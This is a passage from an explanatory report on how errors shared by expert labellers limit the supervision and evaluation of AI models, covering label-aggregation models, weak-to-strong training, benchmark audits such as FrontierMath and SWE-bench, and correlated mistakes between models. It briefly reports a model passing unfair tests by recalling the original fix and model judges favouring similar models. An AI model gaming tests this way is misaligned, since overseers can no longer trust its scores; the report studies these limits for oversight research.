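Counting disagreements gives $d$ but barely limits $s$, the rate of shared errors. With 92% agreement, average accuracy could be anywhere from 4% to 96%. The analyst gets 95.8% only by assuming that errors are independent, which makes $s$ tiny.

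Shared errors also limit what a tie-breaker can do. Many labelling projects send only disputed items to a third, more senior person. Even if that person never made a mistake, the chemists' dataset would end up 84% correct, because nobody would recheck the 16% on which both were wrong.

### Adding more labellers

Suppose the company adds a third labeller, a model that is also right on 80% of items but whose mistakes are unrelated to the chemists'. It agrees with each chemist on 68% of items. Because the chemists share mistakes, the three-person equations now overestimate each chemist's accuracy at 95.8% and underestimate the model's at 69.6%.

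The effect on individual items is larger. On 28% of items, the chemists agree with each other and the model disagrees. With these estimated accuracies and equally common labels, Dawid and Skene's formula gives the chemists' answer a 99.6% probability of being right on those items, but it is right on 54% of them. The estimates fit every pattern in the three sets of labels exactly, so no test of fit would reveal a problem.

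With four or more labellers, the data contain more numbers than the model has unknowns, and a pair that agrees suspiciously often can make the model fit poorly. But adding labellers cannot expose a mistake they all share. Suppose both chemists learned from a textbook that gives the wrong answer on 17.3% of items, and each independently departs from it on 4.2% of items. Each chemist is then right 80% of the time, and both are wrong on 16% of items, as before. Their labels are independent given the textbook's answer, so the Dawid and Skene model fits perfectly with the textbook in place of the truth. If the company hired 100 such chemists, the estimated accuracy of each would stay at 95.8%, and the inferred answers would converge on the textbook's, including its mistakes.

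In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested the independence assumption on an extreme case, repeated answers from the same language model. Seven models judged whether responses to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per item, for a total of 52,500 judgements. On a benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, ten ratings carried only as much information as one or two independent ones. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, a standard latent class model, from the same family as Dawid and Skene's method, underestimated the combined rate of false acceptances and false rejections. The median shortfall was 0.31, and none of the latent class model's 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the rate calculated from the human labels.

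Adding a parameter for the correlation between ratings helped considerably. On the balanced benchmark, the new intervals for false acceptances contained the human-label value in about 90% of settings. But in simulated ratings with a correlation of 0.9 and a true combined error rate of 0.25, the improved model still underestimated that rate by about 0.19. If all the ratings of an item always agree, the error rates cannot be recovered.

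Answers from separate experts are presumably less correlated than repeated answers from one model, so these numbers do not carry over to a panel of chemists. The study also assumed its human labels were correct. Its correction relies on variation among an item's ratings, so it cannot detect a mistake that every rating repeats.

### What a student inherits

A developer who trains a strong student has a further problem, because the student may not copy all of its supervisors' mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, ask which of several weak supervisors a student should learn from and how much weight each should get. In their setup, the correct answer to item $x$ is a number $f(x)$, and supervisor $j$'s label is $g_j(x) = f(x) + e_j(x)$, where $e_j(x)$ is the supervisor's error.

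In their main case, the student can represent only certain functions and learns whichever of them comes closest to its training labels. This splits a supervisor's error into a part $Pe$ that the student can represent and a part $Qe$ that it cannot. After training, the student's mean squared error is

$$\|Qf\|^2 + \|Pe\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ stands for the mean square over all items. The first term is the error that would remain even with perfect labels, because the student cannot represent the whole of $f$. The second shows that the student inherits every error it can represent and filters out the rest. A supervisor with a large error that the student cannot represent may therefore be a better teacher than a more accurate supervisor. In one example by Li and Cai, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's is 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

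To use this result, a developer has to know the errors. Comparing supervisors does not supply them, because

$$g_j - g_k = e_j - e_k.$$

Subtracting one supervisor's labels from another's cancels the correct answer $f$, but it also cancels any error the two supervisors share. Adding any function to $f$ and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged, so a developer cannot distinguish the two situations from the labels alone.

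Li and Cai show the consequences with an example in which three fair coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each worth +1 or −1, describe every item. The student can represent combinations of $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The two supervisors give the labels

$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v.$$

A student trained on the first set of labels learns $2u+z$, and one trained on the second learns $-2u+z$. All of this is the same in two possible worlds, which differ only in the correct answers:

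| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | $\tfrac12 u + v$ | $-\tfrac12 u - v$ |
| Squared error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Squared error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Squared error of supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Squared error of its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weights on supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

A developer who has only supervisor 1 should use it directly in world A, where the student trained on its labels is worse, but should use the student in world B. The best weights for mixing the two supervisors' labels also reverse between the worlds. The student's error is 2 with the best weights and 2.25 with equal weights in both worlds, a gap of 0.25. Li and Cai prove that without some correct answers, no rule can guarantee a smaller average gap in both worlds, even with unlimited unlabelled items.

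The term $z$ is the simplest form of shared error. It appears in both supervisors' labels but in neither version of the truth, and it never shows up as a disagreement between the labels. Because the weights must add up to one, every mixture passes $z$ on to the student in full, and it accounts for half of the student's error even at the best weights.

The exact formulas apply only to squared error and to students whose output is a linear function of their training labels, so they do not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a language model. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic and do not show how often a supervisor's accuracy and its value as a teacher diverge in practice. The impossibility result is more general, because no training method can use a difference that does not appear in its data.

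### When the clean labels come from experts

Li and Cai's remedy is a small set of clean labels, which they call anchors. An anchor for item $x$ is $Y = f(x) + \xi$, where the noise $\xi$ must average to zero at *every* input, so overestimates on some items can't make up for underestimates on others.

A developer needs few anchors because choosing between supervisors requires only a few averages that involve the correct answers. In the example, the developer can multiply each anchor by its item's value of $u$ and take the mean. The mean is about +1/2 in world A and −1/2 in world B, which is enough to determine the weights. With $m$ supervisors, the developer has to estimate at most $m-1$ such averages, however complex the student is.

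Now let human experts supply the anchors on a superhuman task, where their labels contain a systematic error $b(x)$ as well as noise:

$$Y = f(x) + b(x) + \xi.$$

For any function $h$ that the procedure uses to compare students, the mean of $Y h(x)$ then approaches

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)h(x)] + \mathbb{E}[b(x)h(x)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)+b(x))\,h(x)\bigr].$$

The procedure uses the correct answers only through averages of this kind, so $f(x)+b(x)$ replaces $f(x)$ throughout. It therefore finds the weights that best predict what the experts would say.

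Suppose the developer is in world A and the experts' systematic error is $b = -u$. Apart from noise, they label every item $-\tfrac12 u + v$. Their mean squared error is 1, so they are much more accurate than either supervisor. But the mean of $Yu$ is now −1/2, and the procedure gives weights of 3/8 and 5/8, which are best for world B. The student's error rises to 3, compared with 2.25 for equal weights, which require no anchors. The student's error measured against the experts' noise-free answers is 2, the lowest that any weights can achieve.

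The form of the error determines which decision it harms. If $b = -v$, the best weights stay the same because the candidate students do not differ in $v$. But supervisor 1 would seem to have an error of 4.25 and its student an error of 3.25, when the true errors are 3.25 for the supervisor and 4.25 for the student.

### Certifying superhuman classifiers

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, look for bounds on accuracy that need weaker assumptions than independence. They aim to show, from imperfect human labels alone, that a model is more accurate than the average person who labelled the data. They place an upper bound on human accuracy and a lower bound on the model's accuracy, and certify the model if its lower bound is above the human upper bound.

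The ceiling is the square root of the annotators' average agreement with one another. Two annotators agree at least as often as both are right. If one being right makes the other no less likely to be right, both are right at least as often as independence would imply, so

$$P(\text{agree}) \ge P(\text{both right}) \ge p_i\,p_j.$$

For two equally accurate annotators this gives $p \le \sqrt{P(\text{agree})}$. (The full version also counts each annotator's agreement with themselves, which matters little in a large group.)

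The ceiling on accuracy still applies when annotators share errors. When one of the two chemists is right, the other is right 95% of the time, compared with 80% overall, so the assumption holds. The ceiling is $\sqrt{0.92}$, or 95.9%, well above their true accuracy of 80%. High agreement therefore cannot show that annotators are accurate, but a low rate can be informative. Equally accurate annotators who agree on only 68% of items cannot be right on more than 82.5%.

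The model's rate of agreement with the combined human label, usually a majority vote, serves as a lower bound on its accuracy. This assumes that where the human label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. With two possible answers, the model must avoid more of the human mistakes than it repeats, which is the same condition as in the medical example. Shared errors can violate this condition. If one chemist stands in for the model and the other supplies the human label, the first avoids only 20% of the second's mistakes. The lower bound is then 92%, although the first chemist's actual accuracy is 80%.

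Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which people named the most common colour or shape in a computer-generated picture of 20 to 40 objects. Both assumptions held. When the human label was wrong, the stronger model was right every time on colours and 89.5% of the time on shapes. But both tasks require counting, and people lose track where a program that detects each object does not. Such a model is unlikely to repeat human mistakes, so the test provides little evidence that the assumptions hold for models that learned from human labels.

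They then applied the method to two language benchmarks without known answers. In classifying sentences as positive or negative, StructBERT agreed with the human labels 97.1% of the time, above a human ceiling of 96.0%. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, SemBERT reached 91.9%, above a ceiling of 90.4%. The method gave about 62% confidence that StructBERT beats the average annotator and 99.99% confidence that SemBERT does. These confidence figures cover only the uncertainty from a limited sample of test items. They don't include the chance that a model shares the annotators' mistakes, which seems a real possibility on benchmarks whose training data people also labelled.

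With a large panel of the textbook-trained chemists, a certificate can pass a model that is less accurate than the average chemist. The chemists' ceiling is 95.9%, and their majority vote almost always matches the textbook. A model that always gives the textbook's answer would pass with a floor near 100%, although it is right on only 82.7% of items, slightly more than the average chemist's 80%. If the model also gave wrong answers on another 4% of items, all of which the textbook has right, it would agree with the panel on 96% and still pass, but its true accuracy would be only 78.7%. A model that was right on every item would agree with the panel on only 82.7% and fail.

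Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels, where possible, to check the assumptions. Another chemist could not supply these labels for the reaction that chemists in general misunderstand.

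## Audits of expert labels on the hardest tasks

An audit can sometimes show how often experts are wrong if the auditors have something the original labellers lacked, such as more time, a program that checks the answer or a record of what happened next. Counting how often experts agree cannot show this. Most of the audits below concern benchmarks, which are sets of test problems that developers use to measure AI models. Auditors have found faults in a large share of the problems in four prominent benchmarks, but many of these faults are unrelated to the limits of expert ability.

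### FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark with more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days, and its answer is a large number or a complicated mathematical object that a program checks against the answer key. At the benchmark's launch, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem for correctness. Second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 5% of problems. Epoch AI later cautiously estimated the error rate at 10%, though it then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

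In 2026 Epoch reviewed the benchmark again with the help of AI models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. After people had checked the flags, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

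The research-level problems in Tier 4 were no more error-prone than the rest. Epoch found faults in 19 of 50 (38%), compared with 128 of 300 (43%) in the three easier tiers. But it removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 128 in the easier tiers. If these were the problems Epoch could not repair, Tier 4 problems were much harder to repair. However, the numbers are small, and Epoch gave no reasons for the removals in the changelog.

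Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the faults as "small but critical errors" and adds that every model's score rose while the rankings stayed similar. Two earlier repairs in Tier 4, from January 2026, give some idea of such errors, and neither suggests that a mathematician had misunderstood the mathematics. In one, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the grading program was at fault, and regrading showed that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. In the other, the problem statement contained a mistake.

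### Software tests as answer keys

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. The model is given a description of the bug and the unrepaired code, and must write a change that passes the hidden tests accompanying the original programmer's fix. These tests serve as the gold label, so a change counts as correct if and only if it passes them all. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers vet 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500.

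A second audit found many faults that this vetting had missed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the bug description, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description, and 5.1% had other faults.

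The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them. Unfair tests make models fail, so this sample overrepresents problems with unfair tests. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which would be the overall rate if the other 362 had no faults. The audit did not examine those 362. Their tests can be passed, since o3 passed them, but some may accept bad code.

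Models can also pass an unfair test if they have memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included the approximate release in which Django, a web framework, introduced a parameter that the tests required but the description did not mention.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* starts from all 731 public tasks. An automated filter studied the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed:

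- AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code over several passes, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five engineers examined each flagged task and formed a view before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken, which, unlike the 59.4%, is a share of the whole public benchmark. However, the estimate treats every task the filter didn't flag as sound. The filter may have missed tests that are too lenient, since a model that passes such a test leaves no failure to investigate. Even so, flagged tasks whose main fault was a lenient test made up 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, but only 4.1% according to the agents. The best model at the time passed 80.3% of tasks, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed broken tasks amounting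 to at least a tenth of the benchmark.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected the 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* from specialists in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. They rejected questions that leading models could already answer, and experts reviewed the rest in two stages (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025).

Rejecting questions that models answer correctly makes the exam harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and that models never match a wrong key but answer 80% of the other questions correctly. The filter then removes 76% of submissions, all with correct keys, and the share with wrong keys rises to 5 in 24, or 21%. With weaker models that answer only half of the correctly keyed questions, the share would rise to about 10%.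 The problem grows as the filtering models improve, and expert review has to catch the errors afterwards.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam after trying its own system on them and noticing errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it combined human review with AI analysis and found that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading when compared with published research. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers had not required a full accuracy check. Scale AI later revised its paper and reported an error rate of 18% from its own checks. Audits also rely on expert judgement, especially when deciding whether an answer is misleading, so they can produce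 different error rates.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation. Several models then attempted each question eight times to show where they all contradicted the answer key, and the team's own experts decided whether the question was sound. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. For repairable questions, two expert teams worked separately on corrections, models proposed others, and the in-house experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain.

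The 1,143 revised questions include some where only the explanation was repaired, so not all of them had wrong answers. Among the questions that failed the first check, 37% of those in mathematics and 38% of those in biology and medicine had wrong answers. When Zhai and colleagues retested models on questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%, and the other models also gained 30 to 40 points. They take this as evidence of how much the flawed questions had lowered scores. But models had helped with the repairs, so part of the gain may have come from the new answer key being closer to what models tend to answer.

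### Sorting the errors

The audits found at least four kinds of error, and each has different implications for the argument about superhuman tasks.

| Kind of error | Example | What would usually prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Wrong molecular masses make a chemistry problem impossible to solve | The same expert, with more time |
| Ambiguous question | The wording allows two defensible answers | Clearer wording |
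| Faulty test | A program rejects a working fix because a function has the wrong name | A better test |
| Mistake of understanding | The expert holds a false belief about the subject | Knowledge that the expert lacks |

Slips would occur on any task that requires long calculations. In Zhai and colleagues' chemistry example, three protein molecules and three lipid molecules had to have a certain total mass, but the masses in the question did not add up. A database question asked for the cost of a search without storing intermediate results, but the official solution ignored that condition.

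Faulty tests are more troubling for anyone who trains on them, because they produce systematic errors. A test that requires a particular function name rejects nearly every solution that uses a different one, and a model could learn to guess what the tests check for. But these errors come from how the tests were made. OpenAI points out that programmers wrote them to check one specific change to their own code. Engineers who looked closely could see the problem, so it isn't evidence that the task was beyond them.

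Only errors that come from misunderstanding directly support premise 3 of the argument, that experts' errors on superhuman tasks are often systematic, because a false belief affects every question that depends on it. The published error rates don't count these errors separately. Epoch's description of small errors suggests that few in FrontierMath were of this kind, and the software audits mostly found bad tests and incomplete instructions. The chemistry and biology answers that contradict published research are more likely to come from misunderstanding, but an expert can also contradict the literature through carelessness.

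Audit reports on individual questions often don't show whether the expert misunderstood the problem or made a careless mistake. In one medical question, the patient had complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem, and the auditors changed the answer to the midbrain, where the nerve begins. The question's author may have misunderstood the anatomy or marked the wrong option by accident. An auditor could find out by asking the author to answer again without seeing the correction.

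Another question concerned speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes the next words of a text and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects them. The author asked how often the target accepts a proposal when the same model plays both roles. The probability of acceptance is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right),$$

which is exactly 1 when the two are identical. The key said that the rate was slightly below 1, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to 1 and attributed the error to confusing theory with implementation. That would be a mistake of understanding, but if the author was asking about real hardware, the original answer was defensible and the question was merely ambiguous.

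Their larger-scale breakdown of errors is also ambiguous. Type 3 was the most common fault in the explanations for mathematics and biomedical questions, at 40% and 45% of faults respectively. Their list defines type 3 as steps that contradict established facts, but their analysis describes it as missing information. If the definition is right, many experts may have believed something false, but if the description is right, they mostly left out steps.

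### A pattern that patients exposed

A study of knee pain gives a clearer example of systematic error because it compared expert judgements with patients' reports rather than with another expert's opinion. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from 1950s Britain and runs from 0 to 4. Black patients in the United States tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade. This difference could come from stress or other causes outside the knee, or from damage that the grades do not capture.

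In *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested the second explanation by training a neural network on knee X-rays, using each patient's reported pain as the label instead of the radiologist's grade. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, and the network's scores accounted for 43%. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. The network's only input was the X-rays, so the X-rays probably contain signs of painful damage that the standard grades miss.

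The error fits premise 3 because it recurs in a recognisable group of patients, and further readings by radiologists trained on the same scale would repeat it. Pierson and colleagues also found that the improvement depended on a racially and economically diverse set of patients. Patient reports can therefore reveal a pattern of error only if the affected patients are in the data.

Pain is not the same as joint damage, so the study does not prove that any particular grade was wrong. The radiologists may also have applied the scale exactly as they learned it, in which case the scale was at fault rather than their readings, though this makes little difference to a model trained on the grades.

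### Errors that no auditor recognises

An audit counts the errors that the auditors recognise. If a fraction $e$ of gold labels are wrong, and auditors recognise a wrong label with probability $d$, then an audit without false alarms will report a rate of

$$e \times d.$$

FrontierMath shows how small $d$ can be. If 42% of the problems already had errors in 2024, the second reviewers, who found errors in 5%, caught about one in eight of the problems with errors. The comparison is rough, because Epoch later added harder problems and may have counted errors differently. Epoch drew the subsample at random, so the choice of problems does not explain the low rate, but random sampling cannot correct for errors that reviewers miss in the problems they check. The review behind the 42% figure also has an unknown $d$, so it may have missed errors too.

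Selecting items that models fail raises the reported error rate, as with the 138 software problems, while auditors' failure to recognise errors lowers it. These effects do not cancel predictably. An audit of failed items also misses wrong labels that models happen to match. The first check by Zhai and colleagues has a similar weakness, because a question could get a closer look if strong models kept missing the key, but not if they repeated the key's mistake.

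A second audit helps only partly. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a pond by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and the same calculation works for errors. If two teams each find 80 wrong labels in a dataset and 64 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\frac{80 \times 80}{64} = 100,$$

so both teams together have probably missed 4. Now suppose that the dataset contains another 40 wrong labels, based on a belief that both teams share. Neither list changes, and the estimate is still 100. The method assumes that each team has some chance of finding every error, which is the assumption that fails on mistakes shared by a whole profession.

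Auditors also mistake some correct labels for errors, so the true error rates could be lower than the reported ones. For example, an auditor who shared the chemists' false belief about the reaction would wrongly change the label on any of those 20 answers that the panel had happened to mark correctly.

### Whether auditors can keep repairing the labels

Epoch repaired 135 of 147 faulty problems, and Zhai and colleagues revised far more questions than they left uncertain. These results suggest that developers can pay for an audit to fix errors in gold labels. Whether this will work on superhuman tasks depends on what made the repairs possible.

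Some repairs needed only more careful work by people who already knew enough. More time would probably have prevented many errors in *Humanity's Last Exam*, whose reviewers had minutes per question. Extra time helps with slips and unclear wording, but it can make an expert with a false belief more confident in the wrong answer.

Other repairs relied on checks that did not depend on expert opinion. The answer key for an algebraic geometry question in the exam gave a plausible but false formula. Working out small cases by hand exposed the error, and the correct formula is $n(n+1)/2$. Engineers could run the software tests, and Pierson and colleagues could consult patients' reports. Such checks, of which formal proof is the strictest, remain useful however hard a problem was to solve. But if a developer can apply one to every item, experts no longer supply the labels and the task is not superhuman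 in the sense used here. A check that covers only some items can correct a false belief about the rest only if someone notices that the same belief influenced their labels.

Much of the FrontierMath repair began when AI models flagged possible errors. Earlier human review had missed most of the errors, but reviewers confirmed many of them once a model had pointed them out. This is the best evidence for the optimistic view, since a mistake is often easier to recognise after someone else has found it. OpenAI argues that benchmark faults are easier to detect now than even a short time ago, because better models can inspect tests and code more deeply. On this view, expert supervision is limited by what experts can recognise with help, which is much more than they notice alone.

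FrontierMath's format made its labels easier to audit. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted answers that a solver has less than a 1% chance of guessing, so two solvers with unrelated mistakes will rarely reach the same wrong answer. A match between a model's answer and the key is therefore much stronger evidence that both are correct than a match on a question with two possible answers. If they differ, at least one is wrong, and a mathematician can check both solutions for the mistake.

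A model's disagreement with the answer key is less useful when the expert cannot tell which is right. Zhai and colleagues tried to repair questions only in fields where they thought reviewers could reliably establish correctness. They treated a question as uncertain if experts could not settle their disagreement or lacked the necessary knowledge. In physics, engineering and the humanities, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the questions that failed the first check had uncertain answers. If an expert defers to the model on such a question, the label is the model's rather than the expert's, and if the expert overrules the model, any error in the key remains.

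## Mistakes that experts and AI models share

Comparing a model's answers with an expert's can reveal the expert's mistakes, but only those the model doesn't also make. Shared mistakes also limit correction, since gold loss correction passes on an expert's error mainly where the weak labels repeat it. Most studies of shared mistakes compare models with each other and find a lot of overlap. The few that compare models with experts find less overlap, though still more than expected by chance.

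### Why mistakes might coincide or differ

Experts and models may have learned from the same sources. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) note in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, a proposal for auditing medical AI, that a language model trained largely on human medical text may absorb the habits of thought that mislead clinicians. If chemistry textbooks misdescribe a reaction, the small model in the earlier example was probably trained on the same false account that the panel read. Tuning on human ratings could strengthen the effect, because raters reward answers that look right to them, including answers that repeat their own mistakes.

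Hard items can cause overlap even between labellers who have nothing in common. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that a labeller is wrong on item $x$, and suppose that it is the same for two labellers whose mistakes on any given item are independent. They are both wrong on a share of items equal to

$$\mathbb{E}[e(x)^2] = \bar{e}^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(e(x)),$$

where $\bar{e}$ is their average error rate. If each is wrong 5% of the time on half of the items and 35% of the time on the other half, the average is 20%. Both are wrong on 6.25% of items, compared with 4% if all items were equally hard. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than independence predicted.

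Errors that overlap only because some items are hard do less harm than errors from a shared false belief. In the example, the correct label is still the more probable one on every item, so additional labellers would find it.

There are also reasons to expect experts and models to make different mistakes. Physicians make errors when tired and give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. Language models invent references and may change a diagnosis when the same clinical facts appear in a different order. Some failures, such as anchoring on a first impression, have the same name in physicians and models, but Amoei and colleagues warn that this does not mean they occur on the same cases.

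When an expert and a model both get an open question wrong, they may give different answers, and their disagreement then shows that at least one answer is wrong.

### Comparisons between models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measures how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

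| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer | 42.3% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models chose at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |

The chance levels differ because most Hugging Face questions have ten options and HELM questions have four. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded chance. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched, and the models' ratings also differed from human ratings in highly correlated ways.

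More accurate models shared more of their errors. On HELM, the regression by Kim and colleagues gives a shared-error rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture also shared more errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for the others, they tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and to understate the accuracy of stronger ones.

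These figures probably exaggerate how many mistakes the models share. They compare agreement with random choice, but even models that err independently would agree more often than that, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Faulty answer keys are a more serious problem. Suppose that the key is wrong on 3% of four-option questions and that two strong models give the true answer on all of them. If both models are really wrong on another 3% of questions, where they pick a wrong option at random, their answers match on 67% of the questions they are both marked wrong on. For two weaker models that are really wrong together on 27% of questions, the figure is 40%. The more accurate pair agrees more often, although neither pair's real mistakes match more often than chance.

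*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter chance level that accounts for each model's preferences among the wrong options. It compares GPT-4.1 with three newer Claude models on 46 difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them (71%, compared with 38% expected by chance). The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. Claude Opus 4.7 matched GPT-4.1 on 6 of the 12 questions that both missed, which could be luck. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that tempting options do not explain all of the overlap.

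Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that also uses the models' probabilities:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models give the same answer if each picks an option according to its own probabilities. The term $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement to expect from independent models that are equally accurate. For questions with $m$ options,

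$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{m-1},$$

where $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. If both averages are 0.8 and there are four options, independent models would agree 65% of the time. If the models actually agree 84% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.54. Independent models score 0.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On two collections of hard questions, similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which is consistent with tuning as a cause but does not establish it. Errors in the answer keys could also inflate these results.

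Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. In weak-to-strong training, students gained less on tasks where they resembled their supervisors more. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjustment for the accuracy gap.

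### Numerical estimates and forecasts

When questions have numerical answers, researchers can measure the size and direction of each error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi problems (rough estimates of quantities that are hard to determine exactly). They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into the model's average error on that question and the attempt's deviation from that average.

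The average error on each question accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors. Most of the error was therefore systematic, so averaging repeated answers could not cancel it. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. It would have fallen by 74% to 79% if the answers had been unbiased on each question. When the models saw one another's answers and revised their own over three rounds, the spread within a team fell by 93%, but the systematic error hardly changed.

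Different models also made similar errors. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.827 across the 105 pairs of models. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflate this figure, and measures less sensitive to them give 0.64 to 0.67. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the turning point near two million. That tendency explains only a small part of the correlation, because adjusting for it left correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. People also tend to judge magnitudes as closer to the middle of a range than they are, so models and people may share this mistake, but Fortuna and Bertalanič tested only models.

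Fortuna and Bertalanič's audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong answers in the key. Removing these questions changed the models' common error by 5.3%, so they concluded that faulty keys were not the main cause. This also gives some reassurance about the multiple-choice results, though an audit finds only the errors its method can detect. They do not claim to know the cause. Similar training text or the way people wrote the questions could produce the pattern. Eleven of the models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest systems.

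Forecasting questions avoid the problem of expert-written answer keys, because events determine the correct answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. It cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between individual human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. The human figures also come from different questions, so the size of the gap between models and humans is uncertain.

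### Comparisons with people who are not experts

None of the studies above directly tests whether models share mistakes with people. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models with students on 3,202 four-option questions, mostly in mathematics and science. When a model chose the wrong letter, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 49–59% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap fell to 39–44% when Liu and colleagues had the models score the text of each option separately, so it depends partly on how researchers ask the question.

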